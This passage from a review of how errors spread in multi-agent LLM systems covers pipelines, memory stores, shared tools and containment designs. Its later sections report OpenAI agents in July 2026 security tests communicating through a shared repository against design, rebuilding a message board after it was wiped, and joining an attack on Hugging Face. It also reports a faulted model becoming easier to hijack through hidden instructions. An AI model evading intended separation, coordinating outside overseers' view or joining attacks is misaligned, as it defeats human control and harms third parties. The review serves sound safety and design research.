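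Part of the improvement has little to do with the planted fault. On Qwen3-14B, showing agents the problem added 47 correct answers with the fault and 36 without it, because the original pipeline withheld information they needed. The difference between the two gains is too small to distinguish from chance. A three-stage version gives clearer evidence, because showing the problem left fault-free accuracy on Qwen3-14B unchanged at 85% while retention rose from 0.137 to 0.647. In the four-stage pipeline, Llama is a poor test of recovery because it solved only 20% of the problems even without the fault, and the fault did not detectably lower its accuracy.

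Retention also stayed near 0.7 on the other three models, so the faulty message still did harm when every agent could see the problem. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that a wrong draft can override an agent's own evidence. On Phi-4, replacing the faulty message with meaningless filler of the same length raised accuracy by 24 points. On Qwen3-14B, the same change lowered accuracy by 19 points, presumably because the rest of the faulty message was useful.

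All four models are small and ran with their step-by-step thinking mode turned off. Larger and newer models have been tested on how they handle a single wrong draft, but not in this four-stage experiment. The original pipeline was also unusually vulnerable because its agents saw only the previous message, while common frameworks show them more. The fault did little harm on questions with only two possible answers. For these arithmetic problems, a pipeline may not be worth building, since a single call to Qwen3-14B solved 83% of them, while the four-stage pipeline solved 57% even with no fault planted.

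### Chains that weaken errors

Passing text from agent to agent can also improve it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Every agent saw the original request and all earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. From one agent to the next, 35.2% of the tracked claims were corrected, 21.3% remained as unsupported as before and 7.3% became worse.

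The improvement came with a drop in factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents sometimes removed or distorted correct claims along with the false ones.

The order of the models explains part of the result. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the final score of the three-agent chains, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama always last. Llama may make fewer unsupported claims. But in a separate test of different orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 still scored 0.326 and 0.338, well below its 0.418 as first agent, so more than half of the improvement seems to come from revising earlier answers. GPT-5.3 has stronger successors, including the GPT-5.4 that Gong and colleagues used as a sender, but their experiment tested only one handoff, not a chain of revisions.

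## Errors in shared memory and shared tools

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, through records and tools they share. Many systems give agents a long-term memory, a collection of notes stored outside the model. After a task, an agent writes down facts or a summary. When a later task begins, a search program picks a few entries that seem relevant and adds them to the agent's context.

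A false statement in a message mostly reaches agents working on the same task. A single fault can also put a false entry into memory, but agents may read that entry hundreds of times, and it remains after the agent that wrote it has finished. By then the conversation or document it came from may be gone, leaving later agents nothing to check the entry against. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a check on a single exchange can't cover both the writing of such an entry and its use weeks later.

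### How many tasks one entry can affect

Suppose the agents that share a memory carry out λ tasks a day, each task retrieves a particular false entry with probability r, and someone discovers the error after T days. The expected number of tasks with the false entry in their context is

N = λ · r · T.

If a system runs 200 tasks a day, each task has a 2% chance of retrieving the faulty entry, and the error goes undiscovered for 30 days, the expected number of tasks that retrieve the entry (N) is 120. Some agents will ignore the entry, so the expected number of affected tasks is N multiplied by the chance that an agent relies on it.

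The formula leaves out the new entries that agents write after reading the false one. Let each affected task have a chance w of adding another false entry, which agents then retrieve as often as the original. The number of false entries now grows exponentially, and the expected number of retrievals becomes

N = (e^(λrwT) − 1) / w.

If w is 2%, the same 30 days give about 500 retrievals instead of 120. Finding the error after 15 days would cut the retrievals to about 116, less than a quarter as many, whereas without copying it would only halve them. By day 30 there would also be about ten false entries besides the original, so deleting only the original would solve little.

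Lin and colleagues report a similar result from an experiment in which an agent repeatedly turned its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful skills it had started with recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. Finding those derived skills requires a provenance graph like the one in Xie and colleagues' screening layer.

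An error can be caught at four stages:

| Stage | How an error enters or spreads | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | An agent stores a false statement. | Compare the statement with its source before storing it. |
| Summarize | Shortening removes doubts, sources or warning signs. | Check the full text first and keep a link to it. |
| Retrieve | The search returns the false entry and leaves out true ones. | Repeat the search with a different selection and look for conflicts. |
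| Reuse | An agent relies on the entry and stores its own conclusion. | Check the conclusion against the original evidence, and record which entries the agent used. |

### Testing facts before storing them

Some memory systems already select what to store, but based on usefulness rather than truth. Zhang and Li (2026) observe in *ConsistencyGate* that a wrong graduation year is just as relevant, new and recent as the right one. Their gate instead prompts a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source supports a proposed fact, and stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

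Zhang and Li tested the gate on pairs of facts, one true and one with a wrong detail, such as the country someone had moved from, so storing everything would make half of the new entries false. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B. The share of false facts stored can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Source of the facts | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of new entries |
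|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations, 50 pairs | 58% | 30% | 34.1% |
| Shorter conversations, 41 pairs | 93% | 54% | 36.7% |
| Short synthetic texts, 1,000 pairs | 100% | 1% | 1.2% |

The gate worked almost perfectly on short texts that stated each fact plainly, but in the shorter conversations it let through more than half of the false facts. In the long conversations it rejected 42% of the true facts, often because the speakers had only implied them or spread them over many turns, and the gate's instructions require explicit support. Gemma4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B did better on the long conversations, with a false share of about 19%, but still lost 40% and 32% of the true facts. Llama4-Scout lost 48%.

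In the conversation tests, Zhang and Li loaded the correct facts into memory beforehand, and the gate searched that memory for evidence. Rejecting a true fact therefore did no harm in the experiment, but an agent in real use would lose that fact permanently. The preloaded facts may also have made the false ones easier to recognize.

Asking the model more often made little difference. On the synthetic texts, with a looser threshold, going from one question to ten raised the share of stored facts that were true from 93.1% to 94.4% on Qwen2.5-32B and hardly changed it on the other models. One model's repeated answers about the same text tend to contain the same misreading, so they are far from independent. The gate also tests only whether the source supports a fact, so it will store any errors the source supports.

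All four models are well below the strongest of 2026, and Zhang and Li tested none of the leading commercial models.

### What a summary can hide

Agents often store a summary because the full record is too long to reread. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined whether a summary can carry a harmful influence that a safety check no longer detects. They measured hostility instead of false statements because a standard classifier can score hostility.

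One study simulated 200 pairs of online discussions with GPT-4o-mini. Both discussions in a pair started from the same post, but the first agent to reply was hostile in one and constructive in the other. The remaining agents had neutral instructions. A running summary grew with each message, and the next agent saw this summary and the message it was answering. A classifier scored texts from 0 to 1 and flagged those scoring 0.5 or higher.

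The toxicity classifier flagged none of the summaries, and those from the hostile discussions scored 0.085 on average. But the messages that agents wrote after reading them had an average toxicity of 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive discussions. A summary could leave out the insults and still present the exchange as a fight. The classifier missed this because it checks for toxic wording, just as the three-qubit code misses phase flips because it checks only for bit flips.

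Agents also saw the message they were answering, so the summary was not the only route. When Wang and colleagues hid that message, the difference fell from 0.140 to 0.097, and the rise averaged over whole discussions was only about 0.012. So the summaries alone had an effect, but a smaller one than in the main results.

Rewriting the finished summaries still left a difference of 0.086. Removing or rewriting hostile messages before the summary step reduced it to less than 0.001, although part of this gain probably came from keeping those messages from the next agent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the original difference was 0.015, less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and the study included no stronger ones.

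Summaries can also distort claims by dropping the doubts attached to them. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim to an agent in one session, and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had. When the researchers edited the notes, the agent relied on the claim less.

### When a store corrects itself

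An agent that stores its own conclusions may later retrieve them as evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. Each store began with ten records of an invented figure about an invented company. In the main test, nine of the ten had one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a model received eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, which never deleted anything.

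Chen and colleagues ran this 44 times on each of five models: Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4, Granite 4.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B. In 173 of the 220 runs, the store ended mostly false, and in 150 it was at least 88% false. In most of the other runs, the errors were largely corrected. Only eight runs ended between 31% and 51% false, so an average over all runs would describe almost none of them.

Two runs of Gemma ended very differently, although seven of the first eight records were false in both. In one run, the model began with the true figure and went on to give it in 148 of 150 steps, and 7% of the stored records were false at the end. In the other, it began with the false figure and never gave the true one, so the only true record at the end was the one present at the start.

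Early answers have so much influence because the store is still small. The first answer can change the false share by up to one part in 11, and the last by only one part in 160.

Whether a rare error spreads depends on how often the model copies it. Let a small fraction f of the records be false. A selection of eight then contains a false record with probability of about 8f. If the model repeats that record's figure with probability c, about 8fc of the new answers will be false. The false share grows if 8fc is greater than f, which means

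c > 1/8.

A store can therefore become mostly false even if the model ignores a lone false record four times out of five. The threshold is 1/k for k retrieved records. In a further test by Chen and colleagues with the capitals of 36 real places, this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

Those tests also showed that prior knowledge made the models less likely to repeat retrieved errors. When every retrieved record named the same wrong capital, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the places they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best.

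Most of the experiments selected records at random, whereas many real systems rank them by similarity to the question. Ranking returned almost the same records every time, which tended to preserve the initial majority. When one record in ten was false at the start, ranking reduced the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53% to 3%, and when nine in ten were false, it raised that share from 93% to 100%. The results for random selection therefore don't carry over directly to systems that use ranking.

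Chen and colleagues then tried several remedies on stores in which 90% of the answers were false at the start. One was to replace 15 of the 150 answers with verified true entries.

| Timing of the 15 true entries | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| at the start | 20% |
| evenly spaced | 33% |
| at the end | 40% |
| none added | 47% |

Adding 15 true entries at the start reduces the false share to 10/25, or 40%, of its previous value, while adding them at the end reduces it only to 145/160, or 91%. The percentages are rough because each row covers just 15 runs. A repeat with 220 runs per schedule put the last figure at 79% instead of 47%, but the order of the three schedules stayed the same.

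A rule that stored only answers that matched the majority made things worse. Once most records were false, it blocked corrections, and every model ended with a store that was about 99% false. Zhang and Li's gate checks for support in a source instead of counting votes. But in their conversation tests, the evidence came from the memory itself, so a memory full of errors might cause that gate to reject true entries too. Labelling entries by origin helped only when the labels correlated with whether the entries were true.

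Stronger models may not solve the problem. In a test with larger models, all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with mostly false records in the store, though that model now has much stronger successors. The figures are invented and the model has only the stored records to go on, so if most of them agree on a wrong figure, it is reasonable to trust them. The model would need evidence from outside the store to do better, just as the later agents in Bu and colleagues' pipeline needed the original problem.

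The truth was still recoverable from most of the damaged stores. With 90% of the records false, four of the models gave the right answer in only 13% to 23% of single attempts. In eight attempts, each with a new random selection, they gave at least one right answer for 63% to 75% of the questions. A designer could tell from the conflicting answers that something is wrong, but not which answer to believe.

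### Tools and credentials

A shared tool can spread an error even among agents that share no memory. If a currency service returns yesterday's exchange rate, every agent that calls it will calculate with the same wrong number. Comparing the agents' results will not reveal the mistake, because the results will all match.

A registry, the list that connects tool names to programs, can cause subtler errors. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that registers a data-cleaning tool and sets it to write dates with the year first. The setting stays in the registry after the agent finishes. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expects the month first, and gets its analysis wrong. The log shows only a successful call, so an investigator would also need a record of changes to the registry.

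A service identifies its callers by their credentials, such as passwords and access keys. If several agents share one credential, the service treats them as a single user. One agent can then change a setting or delete a file that the others depend on. It can also use up the account's daily allowance, so that all their calls fail, much as a node that transmits constantly blocks a shared bus. The service's log records only the shared account, so nobody can tell from it which agent was responsible.

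Shared services can also let components communicate in ways the designers never planned. According to OpenAI, agents communicated through a shared package repository in July 2026, although the company had meant to keep them separate.

### A pipeline with three levels of validation

Wang measured how far planted content travels through a chain of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions and contexts. Only the planner received the planted content, which could be a false fact, a preference or an instruction. Wang ran the experiment 100 times at each of three levels of validation.

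Without validation, the planner's output was visibly contaminated in 40 of 100 runs, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and the validator's in 75. At least one agent showed contamination in 78 runs, so in 38 of them it became visible only after the planning stage. A preference for some programming language, for instance, may be hard to see in a plan but obvious in the code written from it. The rise from 40 to 75 runs may therefore partly reflect when the contamination became visible.

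| Validation between agents | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Detector for unusual behaviour, with adjustable limits | 4% | 60% | 0% |
| Comparison with clean reference outputs | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Both methods stopped nearly all the contamination before the final output, but rarely kept it out of the chain entirely. The comparison method needs correct outputs from before the contamination, which a system facing a new task will seldom have. Wang treats this method's result as an upper limit. The agents also exchanged messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the contamination spread through shared tools.

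The pipeline has run only on GPT-4o-mini. In simpler single-agent tests, Wang planted content in 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, and each adopted it in at least 20% of runs. Larger models were not reliably safer, though stronger models have appeared since.

A more practical check uses a separate call to the model, without the contaminated context. Across eight models, this reduced contamination by 20% to 79%. Asking a model to check itself within the same context was less dependable. Contamination fell from 20 runs in 20 to 11 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75% on GPT-4o-mini, and rose from 14 runs in 20 to 16 on Claude Sonnet 4, though that rise could be due to chance. The separate call worked less well against planted preferences than against false facts, because a model can compare a false fact with its existing knowledge.

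## Whether teams of agents amplify mistakes or catch them

The messages, memories and tools that carry errors between agents also let one agent notice another's mistake. Each additional agent is therefore another place where an error can enter, but it may also flag errors from other agents.

A simple model shows how the balance can tip. Suppose a team has n agents, each leaves an error in its work with probability p, and the others catch any given error with probability c. The expected number of surviving errors is

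n · p · (1 − c).

If each agent in a team of four makes as many errors as one agent working alone, the team ends up with fewer errors only if it catches more than three quarters of them. But if each does a quarter of the work and makes a quarter as many errors, the team does better by catching any errors at all. This calculation leaves out misunderstandings between agents and correct work that colleagues wrongly overturn, so experiments are needed to find out which case applies.

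### What the factor of 17 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Their 260 configurations combined these five designs with nine models and six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. The teams differed in how their members communicated:

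- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate over several rounds.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs three subagents and reviews what they return.
- A hybrid team adds some direct messages between the subagents.

Every design had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, so each team member had fewer tokens to use than the single agent. The last column below is calculated from the success rates.

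| Design | Success rate | Trace-level error factor | Turns per task | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 | 1.03 |

The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on execution traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents wrote and did. They do not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as one agent. The single agent already failed 53.4% of its tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures. Kim and colleagues put the factor for failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the average success rates imply.

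They also fitted a regression to predict success from the model, the task and several measures of coordination. With the other measures included, the trace factor had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), with more amplification associated with lower scores on tasks that one agent already did well. That interaction was no longer significant after correcting for testing 19 coefficients at once. These results don't prove that spreading errors are harmless, because each design has just one trace factor, the same for every model and task, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from that of other traits, such as the number of turns.

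Checking reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7% in the three designs where agents review one another's work, while errors rose by 4.6% in independent teams. Yet centralized teams completed no more tasks than a single agent. They took nearly four times as many turns on the same token budget, which left fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. More communication also introduced errors such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

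The averages combine very different results across tasks. In financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% because separate agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, and the success rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent teams. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. A centralized team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although neither needed research, and used up tokens on messages about them.

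Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This fits the software tasks, where a single agent succeeded 52.2% of the time and every team did slightly worse. It fits the office tasks less well, since debating teams succeeded 66.4% of the time and a single agent 62.9%. The regression term for this effect is also no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

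The nine models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and three Claude Sonnet models up to 4.5. A later test on web research used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which also have stronger successors now. The best team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model. With GPT-5.2, teams whose agents worked independently again did worse than a single agent, but with both Gemini models they did slightly better.

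### Teams with a faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) deliberately made one agent in a team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by altering about a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. The tests covered six existing systems and four kinds of task: programming, arithmetic, translation and judging texts.

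Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams where all agents talk to each other, and 23.7% in one-way chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same question. In one hierarchical team, two agents debate and a judge decides, so a faulty debater always faces an opponent.

The faulty agent in this comparison was always a worker, never the judge. In two of the other systems, the researchers also tested a faulty orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. Programming scores were lower than with a faulty worker, at 25.3 instead of 29.3 in one system and 22.0 instead of 26.8 in the other. Xie and colleagues likewise found that errors spread further from a hub. A hierarchy may therefore protect well against faulty workers but poorly against a faulty orchestrator.

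Obvious errors often did less harm than subtle ones. When the researchers raised the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the systems did better because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. Sometimes the agent fixing a planted bug also removed an older one that nobody had mentioned. By contrast, adding a comment that a bug had been corrected could get faulty code accepted in all six systems.

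In a team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, a faulty coder reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3%. Instructing every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that read and corrected every message together raised the share to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss.

All of these teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are very weak by current standards. The programming problems called for short, self-contained functions, so an inspector had little to read. In larger projects with much stronger models, as described below, reviewers have been far less dependable.

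### Recovering from damaged hardware

An agent can also catch its own mistake if it can see from its surroundings that something went wrong. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested this on single agents in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* They flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the billions of numbers that make up a language model, and left the damage in place for the whole run, so an agent had to recover using the damaged model. They compared more than 4,300 such runs with about 2,400 undamaged ones.

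Two kinds of error were easy to spot: malformed tool calls, which the tool can't process, and token storms, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit.

| Model | Runs with a malformed call | Tasks still completed | Runs with a token storm | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.0% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.4% | 25.9% | 1.3% | 0% |
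| Granite4.1-30B | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0% |

Some agents recovered from a malformed call because they noticed that the change they wanted had not happened. Others checked the call against the tool's specification and rewrote it. A token storm contains no action, so the benchmark ended the run.

The faults increased Qwen3.6-27B's output by 38%, but runs with token storms produced 96% of the extra tokens. Most of the increase therefore came from breakdowns rather than recovery, although Rubey and colleagues cite it as evidence that recovery uses many extra tokens.

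Other faults gave no warning because the agent still wrote fluently and issued a valid command, but with a wrong number or recipient. One damaged copy of Qwen3.6-27B also became easier to hijack through instructions hidden in the material it read. These attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, while the copy's success at ordinary tasks hardly changed. If every agent in a team ran on that copy, all would share the weakness and none would be well placed to notice it.

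These are mid-sized open models, and the study included none of the leading commercial ones.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People in a group often leave a problem for someone else, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of Claude models.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would have cost an average of $1,445 a patient even with no false alarms. The experiment therefore measured how agents settled a conflict between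 safety and cost, and it included no planted mistake for them to find.

A single agent wrote one version of the program, and a team wrote the other, with a manager dividing it into eight parts for eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

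More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A safety test of one agent, or of a team on another task, would not have predicted these results.

Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system worked no better. The coders tended to keep to their own part even when they saw a harmful result. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on patient data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they knew.

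These three behaviours account for most of the gap in the sepsis task. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage of 24.1 points shrank to 16.8 after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program and discovered the harm, and to 3.9 after they also controlled for whether any agent had tried to fix it. The lack of attempted fixes therefore seems to have mattered more than the failure to discover the harm. One weakness of this analysis is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the behaviours, had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

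Two remedies helped, and they worked best together. The manager wrote a document setting out the whole system's safety requirements before dividing the work, and it made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Compared with the ordinary team, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 31.8 points with both remedies, 26.4 with the lead alone and 15.2 with the document alone. The document did not lead agents to test more often, so it probably made the author of each part more cautious. In the recommender task, using both remedies brought teams to within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where teams remained 8 points behind. The tests do not include the stronger Claude models released since.

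### Agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used newer models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max. Each agent acted for a different user, and the users' requests competed for a shared resource. The researchers compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Agents in larger teams left more of the work to others. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that took any action fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Adding an agent to lead the team and rank the jobs by value improved the results at every team size.

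A team could also have all the information it needed and still not act. In a simulated clinic, the facts about an urgent patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Opus 5 teams succeeded with fewer patients when agents could message each other (69.5%) than when they had only the shared notes and calendar (81.0%). Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when the researchers explicitly told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information about any patient, whoever had called.

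A third setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of the runs it ordered before the message entered its context. Letting only a lead agent place the order did not solve the problem. Among runs that had failed with Opus 5, 47.4% succeeded when rerun with a lead, compared with 45.5% when rerun unchanged. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

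So a lead helped when nobody was setting priorities, but made no difference when the problem was an unread message. These teams also had a harder job than those in the other studies, because their users wanted different things. Their bad results show poor coordination more than the spread of false statements.

### When a team can absorb an error

Whether a team amplifies mistakes or catches them depends on more than its shape. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents and found almost the reverse of Huang and colleagues' ranking. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

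Nearly all of this difference arose when the fault hit the last handover, which carries evidence to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. In a flat team, that agent could get the evidence by another route. When the fault hit an earlier instruction or a tool's reply, the three designs differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The judge in Huang and colleagues' debates also had a second source of information, a rival answer, and so did the later agents in Bu and colleagues' pipeline once they could see the original problem.

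Adding a second route helped more than using a better model. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued at most 4.5%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a similar result for broken tools. Faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the open model gpt-oss-120B didn't keep a larger share of its normal score than the much smaller gpt-oss-20B. The software around the model seemed to matter more, though neither gpt-oss model is close to the strongest now available.

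A second route helps only if some agent is assigned to use it and has the authority to act on what it finds. The clinic teams often had the facts, and the sepsis teams had reviewers, but problems still went unfixed.

To be caught, an error must also be noticeable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that mistakes in software surface quickly because a program can test the output, whereas a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with and early errors compound. Teams are therefore most likely to catch errors in work that they can test as they go. Messages between agents often lack such a test. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 20.7% of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, rising to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing.

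## Ways of containing errors in agent systems

Agents often miss one another's mistakes, so designers also try to limit the damage from unnoticed ones. The designs in this section control what each agent can read and do, how much information reaches the agent in charge, and what happens to contaminated work after an alert. Unlike screening messages or testing facts before they enter memory, these designs mostly don't depend on telling true statements from false ones.

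### Separate contexts

The simplest measure is to give each subagent its own context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent writes a message describing the task, and the subagent reads files and calls tools in its own context, then returns only a final report. If the subagent misreads a log and corrects itself ten steps later, the mistaken steps never enter the main agent's context.

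Subagents are only partly separated from the main agent. As of July 2026, most subagents load the same project instructions and notes as the main agent, so an error in those files reaches all of them. A fork, which is one kind of subagent, starts with a copy of the whole conversation, including any mistakes in it. A subagent's final report is free text, which Claude Code scans for passages that imitate system messages or mention permission settings, but not for false statements.

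Requiring agents to report in a fixed form further limits what they can pass on. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an experimental feature that assigns one subagent to each row of a table. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that the user can require every subagent to return the same fields, such as a file path, a risk level and a summary. If a subagent stops without reporting, Codex marks that row with an error. The form leaves little room for stray instructions or half-finished reasoning, but a subagent can still enter "low risk" for a dangerous file. The form also leaves out any doubts the subagent had, unless the designer includes a field for them.

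Giving agents separate contexts does little to contain errors if they can all write to the same service, as OpenAI's agents could during security tests in July 2026. According to *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough et al., 2026), OpenAI stopped the tests and wiped the shared package repository, but within two days newly started agents had built a new message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

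### Permissions that shrink

Permissions limit what an agent can do with a false belief. EdgeCitadel, the software on which Zhan and colleagues built their system, applies this rule whenever one agent delegates to another:

scope(child) ⊆ grant(child) ∩ scope(parent).

A child agent can use only the permissions that the administrator grants it and its parent also has, so permissions never grow along a chain of delegation. Suppose the parent can control the lamps in rooms 1 and 2, and the administrator allows the child to control those in rooms 2 and 3. The child can then control only the lamps in room 2, and any agent it delegates to can control at most those lamps.

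The leading programming agents follow this rule only in part. A Claude Code subagent inherits the main agent's tools unless the user restricts them, and the user can also connect it to outside services that the main agent lacks. If the main agent runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, that mode overrides a stricter setting for the subagent. Codex subagents inherit the main agent's sandbox, the limits on what its commands can touch, and users can define read-only agents. But permissions that the user loosens during a session also apply to new subagents, even if their own files specify something else. Claude Code limits delegation to five levels deep, and Codex limits it to one by default.

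Permission rules cannot stop an agent from misusing a power it needs. For example, an agent with a wrong schedule can switch on the wrong lamp at the wrong time without exceeding its permissions. Tighter limits also make agents less capable, so *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) advises looking for the tightest sandbox in which an agent can still do its task.

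### Protecting the context that lasts

An error in the top agent's context can influence every later decision because that context lasts for the whole task, while a subagent's context usually matters only until it reports. Rong He (2026) calculates what a system gains and loses by shielding the top agent's context in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*.

Suppose a task produces N findings, such as facts from documents or test results, and k tiers of agents share the work evenly. The top agent then takes in N^(1/k) items. With 400 findings, a single agent takes in all 400. With two tiers, 20 subagents take in 20 findings each, and the top agent takes in 20 summaries. If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that nothing wrong enters the top context is

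(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

For ε = 1%, that is about 2% with one agent and 82% with two tiers.

The price is lost information. In the model, an agent that receives b items passes on each one with probability C·b^(−δ), where C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. A single agent therefore keeps

N · C·N^(−δ) = C·N^(1−δ)

findings. With two tiers, every finding has to survive two summaries of √N items each, which leaves

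N · (C·N^(−δ/2))² = C²·N^(1−δ).

With two tiers, each agent has a less crowded context, but the two smaller crowding losses multiply to exactly the loss that one agent would have. The second tier also multiplies the share of findings kept by another factor of C and by μ, the probability that a subagent does what the top agent meant. Using He's estimates of C = 0.571 and μ = 0.939, two tiers keep about 54% of what one agent would keep. With δ = 0.34, one agent keeps about 30 of the 400 findings and two tiers keep about 16.

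The 82% figure is probably too high, because the formula gives a summary of 20 findings the same chance of being wrong as a single finding. By the model's numbers, each subagent passes on about four findings, so about 80 reach the top agent. If the subagents correct none of them, the chance that all 80 are true is about 45%. The top context is then cleaner only because it receives less information, including fewer true findings.

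He estimated the three constants from existing records of agents at work:

- For C, He took 550 searches that returned exactly one result. The agent mentioned the result in its next turn 57.1% of the time.
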